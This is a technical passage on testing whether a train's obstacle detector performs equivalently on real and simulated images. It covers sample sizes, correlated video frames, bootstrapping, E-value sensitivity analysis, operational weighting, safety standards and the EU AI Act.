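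Simulated images are cheaper than real ones, but making more of them reduces the number of real images needed only up to a point. With 10,000 simulated images, the team would still need about 1,870 real ones to show that the gap is within 2 points. Even with unlimited simulated images, the real miss rate would be uncertain, so the team would need about 1,580 real images, half as many as with datasets of equal size. If the team has reweighted a dataset, the calculation uses its effective sample size instead of the number of images.

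The number of data points needed also depends on whether the tolerance is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Watson and colleagues allow the ratio between two groups to range from 0.80 to 1.25. In one of their examples, a model finds 75% of the patients who have a condition and misses 25%. Showing that the two groups have equivalent shares of found cases takes about 1,200 patients, but showing it for missed cases takes about 11,100, because the same difference in percentage points changes the ratio more when the rates are low. For the obstacle detector, detection rates of 92% and 96% have a ratio of 0.96, which is within the range, but the corresponding miss rates of 8% and 4% have a ratio of 2, which is outside it. A tolerance in percentage points gives the same result for both.

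### Paired images

If each simulated image is a replica of a real one, the team can compare the detector's results pair by pair. Suppose it has 1,000 pairs with these results:

| | Found in simulated image | Missed in simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real image | 900 | 20 |
| Missed in real image | 20 | 60 |

The detector misses 80 obstacles in each dataset. The 900 pairs in which it found both and the 60 in which it missed both add nothing to the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which it missed only the real obstacle and c is the number in which it missed only the simulated one, then:

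gap = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The standard error formula holds when b and c are similar. Only the 40 disagreements affect the result. For example, moving 50 pairs from "found both" to "missed both" would raise both miss rates to 13% without changing the gap or its standard error. The standard error is 0.63 points and the 90% interval is about ±1.0 points, so these 1,000 pairs show that the gap is within 2 points. Without the pairing, the same results would give an interval twice as wide.

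McNemar's test uses the same disagreements to check for a difference. If simulation made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. If 28 of the 40 were missed real obstacles and 12 were missed simulated ones, the difference would be significant, because chance alone produces a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time.

The number of pairs for an equivalence test depends on d, the share of pairs that disagree:

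n = (z_α + z_{β/2})² × d / ε²

When 4% of pairs disagree, a tolerance of 2 percentage points requires 8.56 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or about 860 pairs. If the results in each pair were unrelated, about 14.7% would disagree and the team would need 3,150 pairs, the same number as for separate datasets. Pairing therefore reduces the number needed only to the extent that the detector tends to make errors on the same scenes in both versions. In fog, where the detector misses more, 10% of pairs might disagree, and the test would need about 2,140 pairs.

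Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" when two language models answer the same questions, because their scores are likely to rise and fall together. But the team must record which results belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of language models, saved the result for each of 5,000 test items but did not link the items across conditions, so it could not run McNemar's test and describes its claim of equivalence as only suggestive.

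### Frames from the same drive

All these formulas assume independent images, but neighbouring video frames are far from independent. *Pack and Detect* (2018) found that the areas containing objects in 555 videos overlapped from one frame to the next with an average IoU of 94.4%. If the detector misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next.

Let m be the number of frames from each drive and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive. A correlation of 0 means that the frames are unrelated, and 1 means that the detector always succeeds or fails on all of them together. The required number of images rises by this factor:

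1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Showing a gap within 2 points then takes about 21,100 frames per dataset instead of 3,150, or 1,056 drives. The team can choose how many frames to label from each drive:

| Frames per drive | Drives per dataset | Frames to label per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,152 | 3,152 |
| 5 | 1,387 | 6,935 |
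| 20 | 1,056 | 21,120 |
| 100 | 968 | 96,800 |

Labelling more frames from each drive soon stops helping. At this correlation, the team would need about 945 drives even with unlimited frames per drive. Five frames per drive may be a good compromise, since it requires only about 30% more drives than 20 frames and a third as much labelling. In practice, frames spaced farther apart should also be less correlated.

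Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that correlation is probably high when a car has moved less than 1 metre and mostly gone after 10 metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it looks too optimistic for trains. At 100 km/h a train covers 10 metres in about a third of a second, while the same obstacle can stay in view for hundreds of metres in the same fog. Several drives on one foggy morning may also be related, and if so the team should treat the whole morning as one group.

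Ignoring such groups makes results look far too precise. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The formula for grouped data first adds up the deviations from the average within each drive:

standard error = √[Σ_drives (Σ_frames (s − s̄))²] / n

Here s is the score on one frame, s̄ is the average score and n is the total number of frames. The formula adds up the deviations from s̄ within each drive, then squares the total. The deviations tend to cancel if the frames in a drive are unrelated, but the total is large if the scores are all above or all below s̄.

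#### Resampling whole drives

The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for mean IoU and more complicated scores. It estimates how much a result would vary by drawing many new datasets from the existing one. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) applied it to about 27,000 trials from 704 videos, drawing whole videos to keep related trials together. For the track detector, a team could do the same with drives:

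1. Draw as many drives as the dataset contains, at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Keep all the frames of each drawn drive, and count a drive twice if it comes up twice.
3. Calculate the mean IoU for the real and simulated data, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the differences. The rest span the 90% interval.

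If the simulated drives are replicas of the real ones, the team should draw the same drives from both datasets in each bootstrap resample. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares two methods in this way, on 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes. If the drives are unrelated, the team should draw from each dataset separately. The bootstrap can also give an interval for an IoU pooled over the pixels of all images, even though pooling yields only one score per dataset.

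The grouping can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the track detector has a mean IoU of 0.800 on 1,000 real images and 0.805 on 1,000 simulated ones, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.12. The test statistics in *Equivalence Tests*, a practical primer, divide the distance from each limit by the standard error:

t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + ε) / √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − ε) / √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂)

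M₁ and M₂ are the simulated and real means. With a tolerance of 0.02, t_L is 4.1 and t_U is −2.5. For datasets of this size, the test succeeds if t_L is above 1.65 and t_U is below −1.65, so the team would declare the datasets equivalent. The 90% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.015. But if the images in each dataset come from 50 drives with 20 frames each, and frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.3, the interval is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times as wide. It then runs from about −0.021 to 0.031, and the test fails because the interval extends past the tolerance of ±0.02.

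The number of drives also limits the bootstrap, because a few drives cannot show how much other drives would vary. *RipBench* (2026), which tests the detection of dangerous sea currents, describes its 71 test videos as the effective sample size, regardless of how many frames they contain. It measures variation between training runs separately, which a team must also do in the label sensitivity test.

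### Fog and other subgroups

Every subgroup about which the team makes a claim needs enough images of its own. In fog the detector misses 20% of obstacles, so its results vary more than at 8%, and a tolerance of 2 points takes:

n = 8.56 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02² ≈ 6,850

That is 6,850 independent foggy images in each dataset. With 20 frames per drive and the same correlation as before, this requires about 2,300 foggy drives. If the team can justify a tolerance of 5 points in fog, the number falls to about 1,100 independent images, or 370 drives.

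Public collections of real fog images are much smaller. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one established test set, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. Even when compared with unlimited simulated fog images, 101 independent real images could show equivalence only to within about 12 percentage points at 80% power. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) had 130 foggy images for training and 13 for validation, so it treated its fog results as purely descriptive.

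Testing more subgroups also makes false findings more likely. If simulation makes no difference and a team tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.25%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections and applies them to all the comparisons, including those that a user might prefer not to report.

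Suppose four subgroups have p-values of 0.4%, 1.5%, 3% and 20%:

| Correction | How it works | Significant subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Compares every p-value with 5%/4 = 1.25% | 1 |
| Holm | Compares them in order with 5%/4, 5%/3, 5%/2 and 5%, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Finds the largest p-value that is below its limit of 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% or 5%, and accepts it and all smaller ones | 3 |

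The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of any false finding. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits a search for weaknesses that engineers will investigate further.

Equivalence tests need a correction for multiple testing only for some claims. If the safety case requires the simulator to pass in all ten kinds of weather, the team can test each at 5%, because a simulator with an excessive gap in any of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. However, with 80% power in each of ten independent tests, a good simulator would pass them all only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many images per subgroup, or some 12,400 in fog. If the team instead plans to use the simulator in whichever kinds of weather it passes, it has ten chances to approve the simulator for weather where the gap is excessive, and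 should apply a correction. A Bonferroni correction would then require about 1.7 times as many images.

### Planning from a pilot

The formulas need a miss rate, a share of disagreements and a correlation within drives, none of which the team knows before testing. Miller suggests estimating such quantities from earlier data and sampling whole groups, so that the sample shows how closely the results in a group are related. The team could run the detector on a pilot set of complete drives and calculate the standard error with and without grouping the images by drive. Dividing the grouped error by the ungrouped one and squaring the result estimates how many times as many images the team needs as it would if the images were independent.

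A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many pairs are needed. If 4 of 100 independent pairs disagree, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.9%, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points could require between 240 and 2,130 pairs. Planning for the 860 pairs implied by the observed 4% would be risky, so it is better to run a larger pilot or plan for a number near the upper end. Even if the pilot finds no disagreements, the team still needs data.

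Siebert and Ellenberger show that under the old test for passenger counters, a bad device was more likely to pass if results varied more than expected. An equivalence test uses the observed variation, so a bad simulator's chance of passing stays at about 5%. If the team underestimates the variation, a good simulator is more likely to fail, which gives them a reason to plan properly.

If the data already exist, the team can calculate the smallest tolerance the data can support by multiplying the standard error by 2.93. After the weather matching described earlier, the detector has 1,000 real and 500 simulated images. At a miss rate of 8% in both, the standard error is 1.49 points, so the smallest tolerance with 80% power is about 4.3 points. These images would therefore be enough to test a tolerance of 5 points, but not one of 2 points.

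Watson and colleagues make similar calculations for existing medical data, but stress that the tolerance should be set before the sample size. One of their examples has 4,230 patients, which is plenty for comparing the share of cancer recurrences that a model finds, but gives essentially no power for comparing the share that it misses. The rates they used imply only about 35 missed recurrences in total. The team should also fix the sample size before the main test. If it adds a few drives after each failed test and tests again until the simulator passes, a bad simulator's chance of passing rises above 5%.

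### Failures too rare to count

As a detector improves, its failures become harder to measure. If it has a true miss rate of p, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a detector misses nothing in 1,000 images, its miss rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues show that raising the confidence to 99.99% raises this bound to 0.92%. The 95% bound also works for comparisons. If the detector misses nothing in 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated images, the two miss rates are equivalent within 0.3 percentage points, because a larger gap would require one of them to be above 0.3%.

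A test that allows no misses will often fail a detector that meets the requirement. If the requirement is a miss rate below 0.1% and the true rate is half that, a detector tested on 3,000 images must miss none to pass, which would happen only 22% of the time. To raise the chance of passing to 80% (80% power), the team needs about 19,400 images and can allow up to 12 misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives a similar example with 100,000 images of stop signs. To show a miss rate of at most 0.2% with 99.99% confidence, a component must miss fewer than 149 signs, although a miss rate of 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average.

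Such tests are feasible for a single component, but not for the failure rates that apply to whole systems. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the American rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

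Waymo's taxis in several American cities had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A large fleet can therefore reach such distances, but Waymo did so in public service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked about proof before release. Smaller samples can still mislead. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance its cars drove in Atlanta, while its cars had none. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

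The strictest railway grade requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with the 3/n bound takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single train.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled images would be needed to test a car's perception directly. They start from at least 250 million kilometres per death in German traffic and assume one image for every 1 to 10 metres. They then allow for statistical confidence, the public's expectation that machines be 10 to 100 times safer than people, and causes of accidents other than perception. They arrive at between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion images. Even at the lower end, labelling would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

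Dividing the problem into parts reduces these numbers. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) separates how often obstacles occur from how often the system misses one. Showing directly that the system misses less than one obstacle per 100,000 kilometres takes about 300,000 kilometres without a miss. Developers could instead show that obstacles occur less than once per 100 kilometres and that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000. At 95% confidence for each part, this takes at least 300 kilometres without an obstacle and 3,000 obstacle images without a miss.

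Developers can also use several detectors and count a failure only when all of them miss the same obstacle. If two detectors fail independently, each needs a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the pair to reach one in 100 million. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, testing for these rates takes about 37,000 images per detector instead of 300 million for the pair.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) applies this idea to driverless freight trains that detect obstacles with both conventional image analysis and a neural network. It assumes that each method fails 4% of the time, so if their failures are independent, both fail in 0.16% of cases. But in experiments on small pictures of characters and everyday objects, Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of even their most diverse neural networks had a correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation,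 two detectors with failure rates of 4% would both fail about 2.5% of the time, 15 times as often as if their failures were independent. Conventional image analysis and a neural network may share fewer failures than two neural networks do, but fog can still make both fail at once.

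## Checking the result and using it in a safety case

With the datasets matched on weather, the detector still misses 8% of obstacles in real images and 4% in images from the simulator that makes detection too easy. Before attributing this 4-point gap to the simulator, the team has to consider attributes that nobody recorded. The real images may come from an older camera than the one the simulator imitates, or one annotator may have marked faint obstacles that another would have skipped.

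Some of this information still exists, since image files often contain the camera model and labelling software usually logs who drew each box. Suppose the files show that 600 of the real images came from an old camera and 400 from a new one, with the same mix of weather. The detector misses 10% of obstacles with the old camera and 5% with the new one, or 8% overall. If the simulator imitates the new camera, the fair comparison is 5% on real images against 4% on simulated ones, so the camera accounts for 3 of the 4 percentage points between the original results.

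### Comparisons where no difference should appear

When the information is lost, a team can look for hidden attributes by making a comparison that the attribute under test cannot affect. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. For example, the baselines for simulation compare real data with other real data. If a difference still appears and is unlikely to be due to chance, something else is affecting the results.

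Annotators are easy to check in this way if the team assigned images to them at random. Suppose two annotators each labelled 500 of the real images, and the detector misses 5% of the obstacles marked by the first and 11% of those marked by the second. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The scenes are alike on average, so the annotators probably worked differently, and the first may have overlooked obstacles that were hard to see. If the annotators had chosen their own batches, one of them might have taken more of the foggy images.

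A negative control can also isolate a fault in how the team collected its data. In the ACDC recordings, the camera was behind the windscreen in fog but in front of it in clear weather. A team with that problem could take some clear-weather photographs through the windscreen and compare them with those taken without it. The weather is the same in both sets, so the windscreen would be the likely cause of any difference.

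Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. A small control can easily fail to detect an effect of 4 points, and a control of any size can show the effects only of attributes that vary within it. If all the photographs came from one camera, comparing them can't show whether the camera matters.

### How strong an unrecorded attribute would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden attribute would have to be to change a conclusion. It uses two risk ratios. The first, a, is how many times as common the attribute is in the real images as in the simulated ones. The second, b, is how many times as likely the detector is to miss an obstacle when the attribute is present.

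Suppose simulation makes no difference, and a share q of the simulated images has the attribute. The share of real images with it is then aq, and the ratio of the two overall miss rates is:

M_R / M_S = [1 + (b − 1)aq] / [1 + (b − 1)q]

The ratio rises with q, but aq cannot exceed 1, because at most all the real images have the attribute. The largest possible ratio therefore occurs when q = 1/a:

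B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele (2015) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that this limit also holds for attributes with many values and for several attributes acting together. They call B the bounding factor.

To explain away an observed ratio R, B must be at least R. If a and b have the same value, E, then:

E² / (2E − 1) = R

E = R + √[R(R − 1)]

This is the E-value. For miss rates of 8% and 4%, R is 2 and E is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Suppose every real image came through a dirty lens, while only 29% of the simulated images imitate one. If the detector misses 8% of obstacles with a dirty lens and 2.3% with a clean one, its overall miss rate is 8% on the real images and 4% on the simulated ones, even though simulation has no effect.

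The two ratios don't both have to reach 3.41, since a stronger link on one side can make up for a weaker one on the other:

| How many times as common in real images | How many times as likely a miss must be |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | No value is enough |
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2.25 |

#### Judging whether the E-value is large

An E-value means little on its own. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the hidden attributes that might explain the result, comparing the E-value with the strength of known attributes, and calculating an E-value for the confidence interval.

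Fog is the obvious benchmark for the obstacle detector. It was three times as common in one of the original datasets as in the other, and the detector was four times as likely to miss a real obstacle in fog. Those ratios give B = 12/6 = 2, so a hidden attribute with the same ratios could explain the whole gap if it were more common in the real images. An E-value of 3.41 is therefore not very reassuring here.

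The confidence interval makes the result look weaker still. After matching, the team has 1,000 real and 500 simulated images. The 95% interval for the ratio of the miss rates runs from about 1.2 to 3.2, and the E-value for its lower limit is only 1.8.

Ding and VanderWeele illustrate a robust result with an early study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. To explain the whole association, such a gene would need risk ratios of about 21 with both smoking and cancer, or 15.5 to explain the lower confidence limit.

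#### Sensitivity to the tolerance

The team also needs to know whether a hidden attribute could be concealing a gap larger than the tolerance. Kabata and Imai (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data*, adapt the E-value to this question. They replace R with κ, the factor between the confidence limit and the largest acceptable ratio:

E = κ + √[κ(κ − 1)]

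Suppose the detector misses 8.0% of obstacles in 5,000 real images and 7.9% in 5,000 simulated ones, and the simulated rate may be at most 2 percentage points below the real one. The largest acceptable ratio of real to simulated miss rates is 8/6, or about 1.33. The upper 95% confidence limit for the observed ratio is about 1.16, so the simulator passes. But κ is only 1.15 and the E-value is about 1.6, so a fairly weak hidden attribute could overturn the result.

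Kabata and Imai found large differences in E-values between medical studies that had all passed their tests. A study of kidney transplants from donors with HIV had an E-value of 2.78 at its confidence limit. A trial of robotic stomach surgery had an E-value of 2.53 for its estimate but only 1.02 at its confidence limit. Its robotic group had only 48 patients, and a larger trial might have given a much more robust result.

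Tolerances in percentage points need a different calculation, which Ding and VanderWeele also provide. If p_R and p_S are the matched miss rates, the true gap for scenes with the real images' mix of the hidden attribute lies in this range:

p_R − B p_S ≤ true gap ≤ p_R − p_S / B

If both risk ratios for a hidden attribute are 2, B is 4/3. The true gap could then be anywhere from 2.7 to 5 points, given the observed gap of 4 points. That attribute alone could therefore bring the true gap up to a tolerance of 5 points.

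#### Limits of the E-value

An E-value is always larger than the ratio it is calculated from, which can make a weak result look strong. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives E-values of 1.43 for a ratio of 1.1 and 2.36 for a ratio of 1.5.

The E-value also depends on whether the team counts misses or detections. Miss rates of 8% and 4% give an E-value of 3.41, but the same results expressed as detection rates of 92% and 96% give 1.26. The team should say which it used and compare the E-value only with risk ratios for the same outcome.

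Kabata and Imai report the criticism that an E-value is essentially the original result in another form. It adds no evidence about whether a hidden attribute exists, and it does not account for other errors, such as wrong fog tags or missing labels. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026), which proposes an alternative, repeats a warning from the E-value literature that nobody knows the true strength of an unmeasured confounder. The calculation can help decide which attributes to investigate, but a large E-value does not remove the need to record the camera model.

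### From a matched comparison to performance in service

Because the team chooses the mix of scenes, a matched comparison doesn't show how often the detector will miss an obstacle in service. For example, if the detector misses 5% of real obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog, it misses 12.5% on matched datasets with equal amounts of each. On a line where only 5% of encounters with obstacles happen in fog, it would miss 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%.

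In general, the miss rate in service is:

M_service = Σ h(k) m(k)

Here m(k) is the miss rate in situation k, and h(k) is the share of encounters with obstacles that happen in that situation. The share of running time is not a safe substitute for h(k). If it is foggy for 5% of running time but people walk on the track more often on foggy mornings, fog might account for 10% of encounters, and the overall miss rate would be 6.5%.

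#### The CUBICS study

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a method for keeping track of performance in each situation. It divides the ODD into combinations such as "rain, night" and counts the detector's successes and failures separately in each. If the detector finds r people and misses s in one situation, the method estimates:

recall = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

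With no data, the estimated recall (the share of people found) starts at 50% and its uncertainty at 1, the maximum. The method then combines the estimates for each situation into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that separately records how much evidence is missing.

The researchers tested a YOLOv12 detector on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, the collection of American street scenes. These are some of the results for pedestrians:

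| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled failure rate of 34.7% is close to the rate on clear days, but the failure rate in fog at dawn or dusk is about 75%. Only 22 people were in that situation, so the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 10% to 43%. The detector still seems to do much worse there than on clear days, although several of the 22 may come from the same image, which would make the interval too narrow. The comparison doesn't show that fog is the cause, because the researchers did not match the situations on distance or occlusion.

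Weighting the situations by their shares of the dataset necessarily gave the same overall recall as pooling, 65.3%. To estimate performance on a particular road network, a team would have to supply the shares for that network. In the dataset, 0.09% of pedestrians appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If 5% did in service, overall recall would fall to about 63.3%, but someone who saw only that total would still not notice the low recall in those conditions.

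The weighted estimate has 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, which gives a 95% interval a margin of about 2.8 points instead of 0.6. Herd and colleagues attribute the increase to situations with little data and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs, and they call the pooled estimate potentially overconfident. The wider interval is a sensible warning if conditions in service may differ from those in the dataset. But both methods produce the same estimate from the same people, so the extra width comes from the way subjective logic combines the situations, not from ordinary sampling error. The separate results for each situation are more useful to a safety engineer than the combined uncertainty.

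With very little data, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. For example, the dataset contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates a recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more cautious than concluding that the detector never finds trucks in fog. However, the 33% comes mainly from the assumed starting value of 50%, so a safety case shouldn't present it as a measurement.

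Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every miss alike, although missing a nearby pedestrian is more dangerous than missing a distant one. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, and it can't account for situations that nobody listed.

### Setting the tolerance from hazards

The tolerance should be based on the harm that a wrong conclusion could cause. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists typical safety goals for a driverless train. The train must recognise dangerous objects in its path, and people who are in its path or close enough to be pulled in as it passes. It must also avoid unnecessary emergency braking. The first two goals limit missed detections and the third limits false alarms, so each kind of error needs its own tolerance.

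European railway rules offer three ways to decide how much risk is acceptable:

- Following an accepted code of practice. None yet exists for safety-critical ML.
- Comparing the system with a similar one already in use. Driverless metros run on protected tracks, so they are a poor model for an open line.
- Estimating the risk explicitly from the severity and frequency of accidents.

Human driver performance is hard to measure, which makes it difficult to use as a reference. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of one error per 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding target. They also cite research suggesting that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

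For the safe.trAIn project, they report a target of at most a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may fail in no more than one in 100 of the situations where it has to act. A team could derive a tolerance from such a target as follows, treating each image as one encounter for simplicity:

1. Start with the system's limit of 1%.
2. Estimate how often the other safeguards fail when the camera detector misses an obstacle. Suppose a lidar misses 10% of those obstacles.
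3. Divide the first figure by the second. The camera detector may miss at most 1% / 10% = 10% of obstacles.
4. Subtract the miss rate that the team expects to rely on from simulation. If this is 8%, the real rate may be at most 2 points higher, so ε is 2 points in that direction.

The tolerance ε depends heavily on the second step. If the lidar misses 12% of those obstacles instead of 10%, the camera detector's limit falls to 8.3% and ε falls to 0.3 points. Testing to that tolerance would require about 82,000 images per dataset instead of 2,280. An engineer who assumes that the lidar and the camera fail independently will probably set the tolerance too high.

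Checking the tolerance for the whole operation also requires weighting each condition by how often it occurs in operation. The simulator that makes things too easy has a gap of 3 points in clear weather and 8 in fog. On the line where 5% of encounters happen in fog, the overall gap is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 8 = 3.25 points, which is too large if ε is 2. But even a 20-point gap in fog would add only 1 point to the total. Fog therefore needs its own limit, or the people whom the train meets in fog could face a much greater risk than the average indicates.

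Calculations like these still require expert judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that engineers may be unable to determine how a particular weakness in an AI component affects the safety of the whole system. They recommend that domain experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set the thresholds together. The team should record each figure with the reasoning behind it, so that an assessor can challenge, for example, the 10% assumed for the lidar.

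### What standards and the law ask of test data

AMLAS and the EU AI Act do not require two test datasets to match, and published accounts of the relevant ISO documents describe no such rule. All of them mainly address whether data suits the system's intended use.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when a function is inadequate even though nothing has broken. According to *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), the standard requires training and test datasets to be good approximations of the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

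ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles. It describes how to build a safety argument, including how to specify and collect test data. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must meet. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise describe existing standards as high-level guidance, and propose turning the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements. A team could add the balance between two datasets to those requirements.

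Neither ISO document covers trains. The 2023 railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI, but Thomas and Conrad say it does not explain when or how engineers may use it. They expect the railway industry to adapt methods used for cars and aircraft.

Under the 2021 AMLAS guidance, which is not specific to one industry, developers should justify that their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep the data for final verification separate from the data used in development. Balance again refers to a single dataset.

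The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that is law. Article 10 requires the test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these obligations until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

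Article 10 will not apply directly to a train's obstacle detector. The Act places railways, cars and aircraft in Section B of Annex I, and the amended text applies only a few articles, not including Article 10, to high-risk AI in those products. However, the Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for those industries, so similar duties may apply to railways later.

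A requirement for representative data can conflict with matching, because a matched dataset may deliberately contain far more fog than occurs on the line. The team can keep a representative dataset for claims about service and select a matched subset for the comparison, or use different weights for the two purposes.

Deliberately difficult test data can cause a similar conflict. Sahu and Carlan recommend adding images that are likely to expose a component's weaknesses, and expect its measured performance to fall at first. Adding such images is a good way to find faults, but it distorts a comparison if the team adds them to only one dataset. Suppose the team adds 100 difficult photographs to its 1,000 real images, and the detector misses half of the obstacles in the new photographs. The real miss rate rises from 8% to 11.8%, and the gap from the simulated 4% nearly doubles, although neither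 the detector nor the simulator has changed.

### Faults an assessor can look for

An assessor can find many faults without rerunning the test, by asking for the dated test plan, the number of images before and after matching, and the results for each kind of scene. To find others, the assessor has to check some of the images or labels.

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets have different mixes of weather or objects | The shares differ, or the overall gap lies outside the range of the gaps for each kind of scene | Match or reweight the datasets, then check the balance again |
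| Single attributes match but combinations don't | Both datasets have 20% fog, but one has far fewer people in fog | Match on the combination |
| The team matched on a consequence of the attribute under test | A comparison of night with day lists image brightness as a matched attribute | Remove that attribute and repeat the matching |
| The attribute records are wrong | People find fog in a random sample of images tagged as clear | Correct the tags and match again |
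| The team chose the attributes or tolerance after seeing the results | The plan has no date, or a date later than the test | Fix the plan and test on new data |
| The claim includes scenes that matching removed | The matched dataset contains no dense fog, but the claim covers the whole ODD | Collect the missing scenes or narrow the claim |
| The team treats a non-significant difference as proof of equality | The report gives a p-value but no confidence interval or tolerance | Run an equivalence test with enough images |
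| The team counts video frames as independent | There are thousands of images from a few dozen drives, and a very narrow interval | Calculate the interval by resampling whole drives |
| Gaps in opposite directions cancel out | The overall gap is near zero, and the report gives no results by weather | Set a limit for each important kind of scene |
| One dataset has less complete labels | Many apparent false alarms in the photographs turn out to be real obstacles | Have people relabel a random sample without seeing the detector's output, and correct both datasets to the same standard |
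| An unrecorded attribute affects the results | A difference appears in a negative control | Recover the attribute and match on it, or report how strongly it could change the result |
| The team presents a matched score as performance in service | The weights come from the test dataset instead of the railway line | Weight each situation by its share of encounters in service |
| The result belongs to an earlier version of the component | The version in the test report differs from the one on the train | Repeat the comparison with the current version |
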